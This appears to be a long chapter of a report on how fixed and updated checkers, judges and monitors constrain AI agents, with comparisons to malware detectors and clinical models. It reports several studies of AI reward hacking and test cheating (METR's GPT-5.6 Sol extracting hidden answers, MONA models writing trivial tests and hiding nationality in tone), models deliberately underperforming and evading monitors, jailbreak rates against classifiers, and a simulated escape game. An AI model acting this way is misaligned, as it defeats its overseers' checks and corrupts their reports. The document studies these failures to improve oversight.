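The successful cases share favourable conditions: engineers can write down which states are unsafe, a safe fallback exists, and nothing in the environment searches for gaps in the rules. These conditions only partly hold for a general AI agent that works on a computer.

For the simplest harms, designers can state the unsafe set exactly, for example by forbidding payments above $100 or changes to a particular folder. They can also apply the idea of a recoverable set. A checker could freely allow an agent to delete a file if there is a backup the agent cannot touch, but it should require approval before the agent publishes a customer's medical records, because publication cannot be undone.

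The case of the three Johns is harder, because whether the action is harmful depends on whom the user meant. Software can ask about an ambiguous name, but designers cannot list every misunderstanding in advance. There is also no known easy check for misleading messages or hidden flaws in long programs. A checker for such harms would have to use judgement, so it would lose the verified simplicity that makes Simplex attractive.

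A safe fallback is often easier to find for software than for an aircraft. If the checker refuses to send an email, there is usually no harm. In Sohail and Haider's study, the two tasks that the controlled system did not complete left no changes in the company's records. But stopping can do harm if an agent is halfway through moving a database or manages a hospital's supplies. Designers then need a fallback that can finish or reverse the job. They also have to test it while the agent is working well, because a backup unused for a year may fail when needed.

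The absence of an opponent is the condition least likely to hold. In principle, Simplex does not require it, because its guarantee covers every command the main controller could give. But the guarantee depends on the model and the safety rule being correct. Ordinary faults may rarely expose an error in either, but an agent that tries thousands of ways to complete a task will find such errors more often, even if it does not intend harm. If a rule blocks the obvious method but misses a harmful alternative, the agent may settle on the alternative because it works.

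The agent must also be unable to interfere with the checker. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. An agent with broad access to a computer might edit the checker's settings, or use so much processing power that the checker responds too late. Running the checker on a separate machine prevents both. Protecting the information that the checker uses is harder. An F-16 pilot cannot change the terrain map in flight, but an office agent may have written many of the files and messages that its checker relies on.

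## Experiments with fixed and weaker judges of AI systems

A *judge* is a model that scores another model's answers or chooses between them. When a judge checks a capable system, researchers can measure how quickly the system finds the judge's errors. Some experiments optimise a system against a judge that never changes, to see whether the system's answers really improve. Others have a weaker model judge a stronger one.

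### Too much of a good score

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a judge that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The judge copies those choices imperfectly, so a system trained hard enough on its scores starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. The score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

Measuring the true quality of answers would normally require people to rate a huge number of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge of quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They froze each small judge, optimised a language model's answers against it, and scored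 the results with the gold judge.

One way to optimise is *best-of-n*: the model writes n answers and the small judge picks the one it scores highest. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones drift from what the model would normally write. Researchers measure this drift as a divergence, which for best-of-n is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of K, Gao and colleagues found that

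true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast selection improves the answers at first, and β how fast the judge's mistakes eat into the gain. The true reward starts at 0, peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at 0 when d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the law gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
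| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and the chosen answer gets worse when there are more than 150 to choose from. The small judge's score for the chosen answer keeps rising, so the score does not reveal this decline.

The researchers devised the law from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. When they trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, the true reward also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d).

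Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may give an absurdly long one an even higher score. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### Bigger judges, more data and retraining

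β was smaller for larger judges. If β fell from 0.25 to 0.125 in the example above, the peak would move from d = 2 to d = 4, and the best achievable reward would double. More training data also helped, although judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the system under optimisation mattered much less. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter judge. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between the judge's score and the true reward was about the same. This is mildly encouraging for small checkers, since the larger model did not exploit the judge any faster. But the experiment covered only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the judge. Gao and colleagues expect that their laws may not hold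 for models that can.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and small judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward achieved with each judge. That reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If the proportion were exact, doubling the reward achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

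They also prove a limit of this kind for a simplified model. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting model is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimising harder raises K, but once K exceeds the other term, the comparisons contain too little information for further gains. No cleverer way of building the judge can get around this. However, the proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real judges generalise. The experiments don't settle the exact formula either. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted slightly better when the labels contained errors.

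*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) surveys other recent experiments, most of which also suggest that the judge's ability is decisive. In a 2025 study of creative writing, which a leading conference did not accept, the size of the judge mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the writer. A 2026 study trained models against a frozen judge weaker than they were, and the models exploited it sooner when it was weakened further. In another study, by Zhou, the judge passed more and more of the models' answers as they trained on school mathematics, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, so adding a second judge from another company may help less than hoped.

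Developers can also retrain the judge on the system's latest answers, which amounts to a versioned update. Gao and colleagues estimated what this would achieve by assuming that their law for reinforcement learning applies afresh after each update. Splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new judge for each, should then add

βd ln k

to the true reward. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 and sixteen would add about 2.8. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining did reduce overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and no method eliminated the problem. A frozen checker that engineers replace from time to time should therefore last longer than one they never replace, but each replacement will probably have weaknesses of its own.

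### Cheating on a fixed test

The same problem appears in software that tunes itself without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored well with a language-model judge. Part of the score was for the agent's explanations, and the judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser came to instruct the agent to begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of those keywords, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

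The developers had tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time. They had in effect overfitted the judge to a small sample, so its accuracy on that sample was a poor predictor of its accuracy on other code, even before the optimiser began to exploit it.

A judge can also be an ordinary program that runs tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability with a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source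 code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

The estimate of the time horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
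| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

This result shows what can happen when a capable system takes a fixed test with loopholes, but it does not measure overoptimisation directly because METR was testing the model rather than training it. Using the test programs' scores alone would have given the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's usual method did. The lower figure required a further check on how the model had obtained its results, and it is accurate only if that check caught all the cheating.

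METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if a future model cheated much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept that the judge will make mistakes and limit how far ahead training encourages the system to plan. Their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, is related to the boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues, which stops receiving rewards when the operator opens the door. MONA's horizon is usually a single step, and they tried the method on real language models.

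In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action at step i if it increases

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. (In practice, later rewards may count for less.) This makes it worthwhile to spend early steps setting up a trick that pays off later. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an approval score Aᵢ, so that training favours actions that increase

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

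The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better programs.

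In the second setting, the model decided on loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. A frozen copy of Flash penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet received almost no penalties. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its accuracy collapsed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference to it.

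The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both, in 25 steps total, would earn 1.75, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. The MONA agent did not, but it became more likely to do so as the researchers lengthened its horizon.

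These were artificial settings with obvious opportunities to cheat, and the researchers had told the programming model to write bad solutions at first to leave room for improvement in training. The approval score also has to be independent of outcomes. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model in the loan setting, the trained model soon learned to influence that copy through its tone.

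A system trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can appreciate, so it will miss brilliant plans that the overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. Training with MONA would probably never have produced that move. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the overseer or writing a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. The researchers do not recommend it for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

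### A weaker model as the judge

In all these experiments, the judge works alone. Debate theory suggests that a weak judge could do better by listening to two strong models argue, but it assumes perfect debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with real models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets, which covered subjects including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science.

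Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, debated, each arguing for a different answer. The judge was the same model or one of three weaker ones. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with having the judge answer alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. It was much harder to beat a judge answering alone. Where only the debaters had read the relevant article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results on text questions were mixed:

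| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | lower |

The two judges in the middle are the most informative because they were weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. They gained little or nothing from debate, and longer debates did not help.

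Debate showed its clearest advantage when the strong model chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether or not the model had chosen correctly. In debate, where a second model argued against the choice, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often. It also rejected somewhat more right answers, but for a checker that usually matters less than catching errors.

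All these models are now old, and Kenton and colleagues only prompted them to debate. Developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. Debaters trained to win might have been harder to judge.

### Success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express the success of a weak judge as a function of the capability gap. They had language models play games between a *Guard*, which acts as the checker, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. Each model received a separate score for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H,

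P(the Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or 9%.

These scores measure skill at one game, so the researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay low until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off when there is nothing left to learn.

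In a simple counting game, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 16 is sure to win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning positions. The more capable models discovered this strategy, and extra ability beyond that brought no advantage. A tiny fixed program that knows the strategy and moves first would beat a superintelligence every time.

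None of the four games meant to resemble real oversight had such a simple solution. The researchers fitted a line to the scores for each role and projected how often the checkers would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of them in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the system's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The Guard's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
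| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer in the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the true benefit at this gap is close to zero.

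The projections already allow for intermediate models, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either score. The Guard then has a 50% chance of success against a Houdini 400 points more capable. If it instead checks a model 200 points ahead, which then checks the target, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance falls to 56% because there are more opportunities to fail. The method also requires every intermediate model that passes its check to be trustworthy.

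In some games, greater ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. More capable models were better judges of debates and better monitors in the wargame, but only slightly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often, but only because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect.

The percentages are rough estimates, despite their decimal places. In the actual games, even the strongest Houdinis won hardly more than half their attempts to slip a fault past the weakest Guards. The 10% success rate estimated for Guards in Backdoor Code is far lower than any observed rate and depends on extrapolating from straight-line fits. The models were also playing roles as instructed, and a Chatbot Arena rating partly measures how pleasant an answer is to read. Engels and colleagues have shown that the effect of a gap depends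 heavily on the task, but they have not shown that a checker 400 points behind will fail nine times out of ten in real use.

### When debate helps a weak judge

Experiments in 2026 partly explain the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can verify. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Compared with consultancy, debate significantly improved the judge's decisions for three of five combinations of models and made no difference for the other two.

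The combinations that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a set of claims to check. In the two failed combinations, the judges checked far less once they had the criticism, and mostly summarised it. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit, so a single criticism may be enough.

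Further rounds did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train a model rather than only to assess it. A weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it read the solution, a criticism and a reply. The model trained this way was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. This is one of the more hopeful results for weak judges, because training puts them under much more pressure than a single test does.

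Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A second pair of advisers produced no useful comparison because the judges differed too little. The method also offers less protection than debate, since two advisers with the same false belief will quickly agree on it.

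*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the most recent experiment, compared human and AI judges. It kept the debating model the same throughout and measured what each judge already knew about the topic before the debate. Only the humans corrected their mistakes. If this holds more widely, studies with AI judges underestimate how much debate can help people, and a small model that has to act as a checker without people may not correct its mistakes through debate.

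### General judges and narrow checks

Nearly all the judges in these experiments were general-purpose, either reward models that score answers on any subject or ordinary chatbots instructed to judge. A proof kernel or a collision-avoidance system, by contrast, is built to check one precisely defined property. A correct kernel, for example, has no errors to exploit, so the results provide little evidence about how well such checkers would constrain a capable system.

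Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak general judges would have done better if trained on debates, since developers had mostly trained them to answer questions directly. A checker that only approves or refuses reveals less than a judge that gives a detailed score, provided that its verdicts are never used as a training signal. But an agent that can submit 150 versions of an action is in effect running best-of-n against the checker.

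A narrow task does not by itself make a monitor effective. The frozen monitor in MONA's loan setting only had to penalise mentions of nationality, but it made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in its tone instead, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor's rule covered only written mentions, so it did not cover the source of the harm, which was nationality's effect on the decision.

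## How unchanging checkers have held up in use

A checker in use may have to work for years while the things it checks change, whereas a laboratory experiment with a judge may last only weeks. The longest record of this comes from programs that detect malicious software, or *malware*, which its authors keep altering to avoid detection. Archives of old apps are dated, so researchers can train a detector on apps from one year and test it on apps from later years.

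### A detector from 2014

Researchers often test malware detectors by mixing apps from several years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. A detector may then have the advantage of training on malware from 2018 before being tested on malware from 2015. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage in *TESSERACT*. They collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained two detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the apps from each later month. One detector, Drebin, adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests. The other, DeepDrebin, feeds the same features to a neural network.

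Their main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the share of all malware that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. With randomly mixed years, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. With the years in order, they did much worse:

| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
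|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 13–15 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Both detectors lost little in the first nine months, then declined unevenly. DeepDrebin, the neural network, did better in the second year, but over all four years the two averaged almost the same, 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones. When most errors are misses, a checker's ageing is hard to notice in use, because a drop in alarms could also mean that there is less malware.

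In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025 with 858,859 apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013. A standard detector that examines an app's files scored 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025, although its scores varied widely from year to year. Adding information about how the apps behave when they run, or how their code is organised, raised the score for 2018 to 2025 to 0.48 at best.

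Detectors for other file types degrade more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained one on three months of Windows programs, and it averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

Changes in harmless apps, as well as attackers, probably contributed to the decline on Android. When Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those from 2013, the harmless apps had changed more than the malicious ones, as developers adopted new tools and Android changed. A detector that learned what ordinary apps looked like in 2013 would have become outdated even if nobody had tried to fool it.

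### The price of fresh labels

Retraining helps, but somebody has to find out which of the new apps are malicious. Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on different shares of the new apps. When they used only some of the apps, they chose those Drebin classified with the least confidence.

| New apps labelled each month | Total labels over four years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
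| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling every app would take almost seven years. Labelling 1% of them would take about 25 days of work spread over four years, and would bring nearly half the benefit of labelling them all. A real app store would have far more to label, since *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day.

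The detector can instead set aside its low-confidence classifications for people to review. This raised Drebin's average only to 0.54, and people would have had to review 29,391 apps.

The method of updating also matters. Kamol and colleagues gave two methods 400 new labels a month. The better one, which Yizheng Chen and colleagues published in 2023, scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–17 and 0.71 from 2018 onwards. The other fell from 0.92 to 0.21, below the frozen detector's 0.36.

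Some newer detectors seem to stay effective longer without updates. *MARD* (2026) uses several AI agents that try to work out what an app is meant to do, and its F1 score stayed above 0.84 across five years of test apps. In the same tests, the recall of an earlier detector, DroidEvolver, fell from 78% on 2018 apps to 8% on 2021 apps. *Moirae* (2026), which also uses agents, was 87% to 92% accurate on apps from 2017 to 2021. However, it missed 23% of the 2021 malware, partly because some apps did nothing harmful while being monitored.

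This result is promising for general-purpose checkers, because the purpose of an attack probably changes less than the code that carries it out. However, both papers are from 2026 and test on apps from 2021 or earlier. If the models behind the agents were trained on later text, that text may have described this malware, and the tests would then have the same flaw as the randomly mixed ones.

### Hospitals, where nobody is trying to win

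Medical prediction models also go out of date, even though patients do not try to fool them. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used records of 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. When a child arrives, the model estimates the probability that the child will be admitted. The sum of these probabilities is a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need that day.

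One study used five years of past records to test a model that estimates each child's chance of being admitted to hospital, with different intervals between retraining. When the model was never retrained, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen child who was admitted than to one who was sent home. The model's average error in the number of beds rose much more, from 2.7 a day to 10.6, in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. It was still fairly good at ranking the children, but it forecast too few admissions. Most of the decline came after Covid-19 spread widely in the region in early 2022.

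Over the five years, the average error was 2.7 beds with monthly retraining, almost as low as with weekly retraining, and 4.1 beds with yearly retraining. Each retraining would take about five minutes on the hospital's computers, and collecting the labels would take almost no extra work, because the hospital soon finds out which children it has admitted.

The same pattern appears in heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports on EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. As the models aged, EuroSCORE came to overestimate risk and the Perth model to underestimate it. A checker that blocked actions above a fixed level of estimated risk could likewise drift towards false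 alarms or missed harms, and its designers might not be able to predict which.

Unchanging checkers seem to age worse when they face opponents, though F1 scores exaggerate the difference. The AUROC of Kamol and colleagues' frozen detector fell from 0.98 to 0.84, about three times the drop in Perth, while its F1 score fell by more than half. The detector still ranked most malware above most harmless apps, but its old threshold no longer separated them well. Choosing a new threshold might recover some of the loss with less work than retraining, though it would also need some labelled recent apps.

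Even repeated updates do not always restore a model's accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023 and adjusted them 12 times in all, whenever their estimates drifted too far from actual outcomes. The adjustments kept the estimates of death and pneumonia close to the actual rates, but did not restore the accuracy of either model. Only the readmission model recovered on both measures.

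### Small classifiers in front of large chatbots

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any company that filters its chatbots' inputs and outputs. Its classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

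Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a version of that design with three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They paid people to search for weaknesses, and counted a weakness as serious if a tester found a method that got detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Running cost, compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
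|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: one classifier for questions, another for answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The *probe* in the last design is a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal calculations. It adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already done those calculations. In a month of ordinary traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of cases on to the classifier. The proof by Ball and colleagues that some models defeat every fast filter does not cover this design, because the probe uses the model's internal calculations.

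A refusal rate of 0.05% is low enough to be practical. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the checker catches 99% of them. Even if all the refusals were mistakes, the checker would raise about five false alarms for each harmful request it caught, compared with about 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The figures for missed harms are much less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 28 per million at 95% confidence. The test therefore cannot establish that the final design is safer than the older one. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found methods that worked generally against the third design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

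In these systems, a weaker model guards a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues built the larger classifiers from Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude model, and used them to guard Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. This seems to work fairly well because the classifier covers one narrow subject and doesn't need to be able to answer the questions it blocks.

Each classifier has been in use for only a short time. In about a year, Anthropic's researchers changed the design three times and moved the larger classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5. A probe also has to be retrained whenever the company replaces the chatbot, because it reads that particular model's calculations. The record therefore shows how well a series of frozen checkers has worked, but there is little evidence of how long any one of them would stay effective.

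### Monitors of the same class as the model

Agents that write and run code can do harm in many ways unrelated to weapons, so OpenAI has used much more capable monitors for them. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it checked nearly all the work of its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The monitor could read everything an agent saw and did, along with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also used older models as monitors, and people reviewed the more serious cases.

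A monitor of the same class as the agent is more likely to understand what the agent is doing, but it may also share the agent's faults. OpenAI reported that its monitor made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, according to IT Brief Australia. The company acknowledged the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it extended this kind of monitoring to all of the model's work with tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without being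 caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Astra's system card called this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack reported.

OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This suggests that Astra behaves better, provided the monitors were equally good at catching both models. But if Astra also reveals less of its reasoning, the monitors may have missed some of its misbehaviour, which would explain part of the drop.

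A monitor can become less effective when the company replaces the model it watches, even if the monitor and the tasks stay the same. Astra uses a looped transformer design. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would adopt and extend this design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

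Fixed barriers also failed in 2026. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

### New versions instead of learning in use

A checker that has to change can still stay fixed between updates if its owners release each change as a new version. Some medical models are already updated this way on a regular schedule. For example, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports yearly updates to QRISK, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke.

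Regulators have written rules to accommodate such updates. A company that changes an approved medical device in a way that could affect safety normally has to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission again, which would make monthly retraining impractical. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their possible risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

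Suppose a company's program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it every three months on scans from listed types of machine, and to release a new version only if it catches at least as many strokes as the old one. The company would have to apply again before the program could look for tumours too. The plan therefore limits goal extension as well as learning.

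The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more cautious. Its guidance on machine learning, first published in 2021 and extended in 2024, covers systems whose models are frozen when the agency approves them, but not systems that continue to learn in flight. An airline could still record flight data, and the manufacturer could use it to train a new version on the ground and submit that version for approval. This is slow, but an aircraft's controls have to behave as they did in the tests.

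*AEGIS* describes software that assesses successive versions of a medical AI under American and European rules. Its developers tried it on 11 successive assessments of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, testing each version on the same 4,067 patients. The software rejects any version that catches less than 65% of sepsis cases. It refers a version to doctors for review if that version catches less than 66% of cases or correctly clears less than 60% of patients without sepsis.

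These thresholds are only for demonstration, but they are so close together that chance could easily decide whether a version was rejected or reviewed. If 300 of the test patients had sepsis, the gap between 65% and 66% would be three patients. A fixed set of test patients also goes out of date, as a frozen model does, so a new version that is better for this year's patients might fail because it is slightly worse for those from several years ago. AEGIS therefore also measures how much new data differ from the old, and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

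*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with a simple correction that raises, lowers or stretches all of a model's estimates, and retraining the model only if this is not enough. A simple correction is easier to review than a full retraining, and would probably have removed much of EuroSCORE's error.

### How an updated checker can learn the wrong thing

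A checker that never changes becomes outdated, but one that learns from the system it checks can pick up that system's faults. Suppose a company uses a checker to approve an AI agent's flight bookings. A frozen version rejects any fare above $110. An adaptive version rejects fares more than 10% above the average it approved in the previous month, which starts at $100. If the agent always books right at the limit, the average rises by 10% a month and reaches $314 after a year. A preference for convenient flights would have the same effect, even if the agent didn't intend to raise the limit. But if market fares keep rising, the frozen version will eventually reject even the cheapest flight available.

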